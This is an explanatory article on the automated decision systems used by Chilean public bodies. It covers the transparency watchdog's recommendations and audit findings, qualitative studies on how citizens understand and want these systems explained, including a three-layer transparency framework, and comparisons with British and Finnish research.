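*Informe nacional de Chile*, by Arancibia Madriaga and González Espina, reports that researchers found 92 automated or semi-automated decision systems in 54 public institutions in 2021, and that a 2024 study counted 117. The difference is a poor measure of growth because the 2024 figure comes from GobLab, a public innovation laboratory at the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, whose online repository started with 50 systems, not 92. *Transparencia algorítmica y sistema de decisiones automatizadas en salud*, by Contreras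 Vásquez and Soto Maturana (2025), gives another total, 127. The 2021 count was probably too low, because it relied on what institutions chose to report. In early surveys, some institutions denied having systems that the press or official channels had already publicised.

Of the systems found in 2021, 78% used personal data and 80% had no information on the institution's website, according to *Transparencia algorítmica y derecho de acceso a la información*, slides by GobLab's director, Hermosilla (2026).

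The Consejo para la Transparencia (CPLT) had worked on a binding rule. According to a project description published by OECD OPSI, which collects examples of innovation in government, the rule would come out in 2023 and require more than a thousand public agencies to report their algorithms. In August 2024 the CPLT issued non-binding recommendations instead.

The Consejo para la Transparencia (CPLT) checked the results in September 2025. Its *Evaluación Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026) covers central government systems that affect access to subsidies, benefits and services. The CPLT sent information requests to 18 institutions that it thought might use such systems, and ten said they did. Six of those ten had no section about algorithms on their transparency websites, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado*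 (2026). Five of the 18 did not hand over everything the CPLT asked for.

The CPLT also looked at ten other bodies that had already created the section. Three had filled it in as recommended, and the other seven said they had no such systems. Those seven may be right, but the denials in the earlier surveys are a reason to check their statements.

### How people in Santiago explained the systems

López, Davidoff and colleagues interviewed 27 people face to face in Santiago about their experience of public services that use algorithms. Their article, *Users' Experiences of Algorithm-Mediated Public Services*, appeared online in 2024 and in print in 2025. They looked for folk theories, the informal beliefs about how a system works that guide how people deal with it. Even a wrong folk theory can affect whether someone applies for a benefit or complains about a refusal.

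The interviewees tended to think that AI and algorithms give the state more capacity to monitor, organise and make decisions. Someone who believes this may expect the state to catch fraud, or may worry about being watched.

The people López and colleagues heard from mostly expressed trust, within limits. They believed in what AI might do in future, which is a weak basis for trusting a system already used to decide on their benefits. They also wanted a human to stay involved, and inequalities in Chilean society limited their trust. A system that applies one rule to everyone can still serve people unequally if some lack an internet connection or the right documents.

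The study also covers the strategies people develop to cope with these systems, and folk theories shape those strategies. In an invented example, a woman who believes the state compares all its records might make sure to give the same address on every form. If she believes a computer has the final word, she may not appeal. Both strategies make sense given her beliefs, and she would have little reason to change them unless someone told her how the system worked.

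López and colleagues conclude that developers and policymakers should take an "intersectional and position-based approach". This means considering how gender, income and other circumstances combine to put people in different positions in relation to the state, rather than designing for an average user.

### Three layers of transparency

The first study examined what people believe, and the second examined what they want to be told. Teresa Correa, a communication researcher at the Universidad Diego Portales, led the second study, and López was the last author. For *A three-layered transparency framework for communicating algorithmic systems in the public sector*, Correa, Luco and colleagues (2026) held six focus groups, with 48 people in total, about systems that affect access to education and health benefits. The groups were also participatory design sessions, in which people proposed ways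 to explain a service to its users.

The researchers object to treating an algorithm's opacity as a purely computational problem. They divide transparency into three layers:

- information about the system, such as what it does and what data it uses
- the relation between the citizen and the service, including whom to ask and how to challenge a decision
- the institutions behind the system, which set its rules and are responsible for it

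Participants tended to assume AI was reliable when they talked about it in general, but when they discussed a specific system with serious consequences, they wanted to understand the institution's process and their own situation within it, and for people to keep control.

These reactions are compatible. Someone can believe that computers rarely make arithmetic mistakes and still want to know why a benefit depends on household income, whether the income on file is correct and who can change it. A reliable program will still apply an unfair rule or use an incorrect record consistently. Correa and colleagues also found that expectations of transparency were closely linked to trust in institutions, so a technical explanation may do little to reassure someone who doubts the ministry.

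Before a decision, participants wanted an explanation that could help them decide whether and how to apply. Afterwards, they wanted one that helped them understand the result and, if necessary, contest it. They also wanted accessible information about the system's integrity, meaning whether they could rely on it to work properly.

They preferred "progressive disclosure", in which a service gives the main points first and lets people open further details. This avoids a choice between a notice too short to be useful in a dispute and one too long for most people to read. It also suits people's different needs before and after a decision, since someone who has just lost a benefit will probably want more detail than someone filling in a form.

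### An illustration: a place at school

Chile's school admission system illustrates how the layers could work in practice, though the example is not a prototype from the focus groups. The system orders applicants randomly, taking account of priority criteria. Its purposes include reducing social segregation and arbitrary discrimination.

Suppose a school has 30 places and 70 applicants, ten of whom have priority. Those ten get in, and the other 60 compete for the remaining 20 places, so each has a one-in-three chance.

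| Layer | Before the family applies | After the child misses out |
|---|---|---|
| Information | How priority and the random order work, and what data the system uses | Whether the child had priority, and the child's position in the order |
| Relation | Where to ask questions, online or in person | Who can check the application for errors, and how to appeal |
| Institutions | Who chose the priority criteria, and why the state uses a lottery | Who audits the system, and who must correct a mistake |

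With progressive disclosure, the first message might say only that the child did not get a place, that a lottery decided the order among applicants without priority, and how to ask for a review. The family could then open the details.

The lottery is easy to explain and involves no hidden judgement of the child. A family that understood it perfectly could still object to the priority criteria or suspect that the school had recorded a sibling wrongly, and publishing the program's code would settle neither complaint. This is a good argument for the second and third layers, even for systems that do not use AI.

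### How far the findings go

With 27 interviewees and 48 focus group participants, the studies can identify ways people reason about public algorithms, but not how common each one is in Chile. The "prevailing" trust was found among 27 people in Santiago and can't be taken as national opinion. A survey could test whether the same pattern holds among people in rural areas, for example, or among those whose applications the state has refused.

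Participants in the focus groups also thought about transparency for longer than most people would in daily life. After a session designing an explanation, they may ask for more information than they would read. One participant's story about an unfair refusal can also make the others more demanding.

People may want layered explanations and still not be helped by them. Researchers could run a trial in which some applicants get the layered version and others get the usual notice, then compare how well they understood the decision, whether they spotted errors and whether they found the appeal process. Higher trust would be a poor measure of success on its own, because a good explanation of a bad system should reduce people's trust in it.

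### Britain and Finland

Some of the findings are not specific to Chile. In April and May 2021, the research company BritainThinks ran online workshops on algorithms in parking, recruitment and policing for the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Of the 36 people it recruited, 32 finished. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) reports that the setting influenced participants' trust more than their prior knowledge of technology or trust in it did. Participants expected more information up front when a bad outcome seemed likely or severe.

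They also arrived at a two-tier form of progressive disclosure. A public body should first tell the people affected what the algorithm does, why the body uses it and how to ask a question. Everything else should be available on demand, including data sets, human oversight, risks and, least important, technical details. Participants wanted all of this information to be public, even though they did not expect to read it unless something went wrong. They counted on journalists and researchers to examine it for them.

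The British participants assumed that the public sector could not afford the best technology and that its algorithms were therefore more likely to be inaccurate, whereas the Chilean participants tended to assume that AI was reliable, at least in the abstract. This difference may come partly from how the researchers introduced the subject, since the British discussions were about public services from early on. It may also reflect timing, because AI became much more familiar between the British workshops and the Chilean focus groups.

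Finland is a useful comparison because its citizens trust public institutions more than the OECD average. Even so, a Finnish government agency found that only 15% of people trusted AI services in 2023 and 19% in 2024. In *Trust‐Affording Action*, Rannisto and Vainionpää (2025) studied how Finns came to trust a Covid-19 tracing app and the algorithmic services of the national social insurance institution. They describe four shortcuts people use: the agent, case, social and interaction heuristics. They also argue that much trust is "quiet", a matter of habit and intuition that people examine only when they become uncertain.

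This complicates the Chilean framework, which is about giving people information. If trust is often a habit, many people will not look at an explanation until something interrupts that habit, such as a refusal. That strengthens the case for giving people good information after a decision. It also means people may keep trusting a faulty system if nothing prompts them to check it.

Together, the studies suggest that people in several countries care about the stakes of a decision and about the institution that makes it. The features most likely to be particular to Chile are the emphasis on structural inequality and the combination of optimism about AI with demands on the institutions that use it. This is still uncertain, because no one has asked comparable groups in the three countries the same questions.

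### The framework and the official guidance

In the guide to its recommendations, the Consejo para la Transparencia (CPLT) asks public bodies to publish which systems they use, which services use them, and each system's purpose, operation and types of data. The guide covers any computer system that supports or replaces an official's decision, whether or not it uses AI. Public bodies should write in plain language and update the information every month. If they cannot explain how a system reaches its results, they should say so and still explain why they use it, when they started using it, and whether it makes the decision or only assists.

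Most of this belongs to the first layer of Correa and colleagues' framework. The guide also covers part of the second layer by asking for a channel for questions or complaints, and for a statement of whether people can use it to object to an automated decision. On the third layer, transparency law already requires public bodies to publish their supplier contracts.

The main difference is where people would find the information. Under the guide, it goes in a new section of the institution's transparency website. A parent applying for a school place is unlikely to look there, and BritainThinks similarly concluded that publication alone would do little for public understanding because few people would know to look for it. The two approaches could work together if the application form included a short explanation with a link to the full record.

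The guide also excludes pilots. Contreras Vásquez and Soto Maturana examined a pilot algorithm for health waiting lists and found significant gaps in transparency about how the authorities had introduced and evaluated it. Under the guide, an institution would not have to publish anything about such a system until it was in regular use, when it may be harder to change.

The recommendations and the guide, which the CPLT launched in July 2025, predate the focus group article. In her ANID profile, López writes that the framework has direct potential to inform public policy, but she names no public body that has used it.

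### From transparency to accountability

The focus group participants wanted accountability as well as transparency, since they asked for human control and a way to challenge decisions. Accountability can also include audits and impact assessments, according to Open Government Partnership's *State of the Evidence Algorithmic Transparency* (2023).

The two studies show that some citizens want accountability, but not how to provide it. An appeal is useful only if the person who receives it can see the relevant record and change the result. Someone also has to look for errors that affect many people at once, since each applicant would see only one refusal. In El Mostrador's *El Estado usa algoritmos que nadie fiscaliza* (2026), experts identified the same gaps in Chile: too little transparency, too few audits and no clear responsibility when algorithms affect people.

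Chile has no control mechanism specifically for AI in public administration, so the ordinary administrative and judicial controls apply, as Arancibia Madriaga and González Espina explain. A new data protection law, due to take effect in December 2026, would strengthen these controls by giving people rights to an explanation, human intervention and a review of automated decisions, though with some reservations for public bodies. These rights are close to what the focus groups wanted, and unlike the CPLT's recommendations, they would be binding. The AI bill could add duties, but the government wants to rewrite it.

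Disclosure also has legitimate limits. The CPLT rejected a request for the parameters that the tax service uses to judge which taxpayers are more likely to break the rules, because publishing them would interfere with enforcement. It has also said that technical complexity alone is not a legal reason for secrecy. Independent audits matter more where a public body can keep part of a system secret, because citizens cannot check that part themselves.

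### A new grant on algorithmic literacy

López is the principal investigator of a new project on algorithmic literacy, funded by a Fondecyt Regular state research grant for 2026 to 2030 (ANID, *Empowering People in the Context of AI Systems*, 2026). Algorithmic literacy broadly means being able to recognise when an algorithm is involved, understand what it does and respond to it.

The project's subtitle names three kinds of transparency: informational, relational and systemic. They closely match the three layers, with "systemic" in place of "institutional". The title also suggests a change of emphasis, from what the state should explain to what people can do with the explanation. The public entry gives no further detail on the project's aims or methods. Four years would be long enough to build and test explanations in a working service, if a public body agreed to take part.
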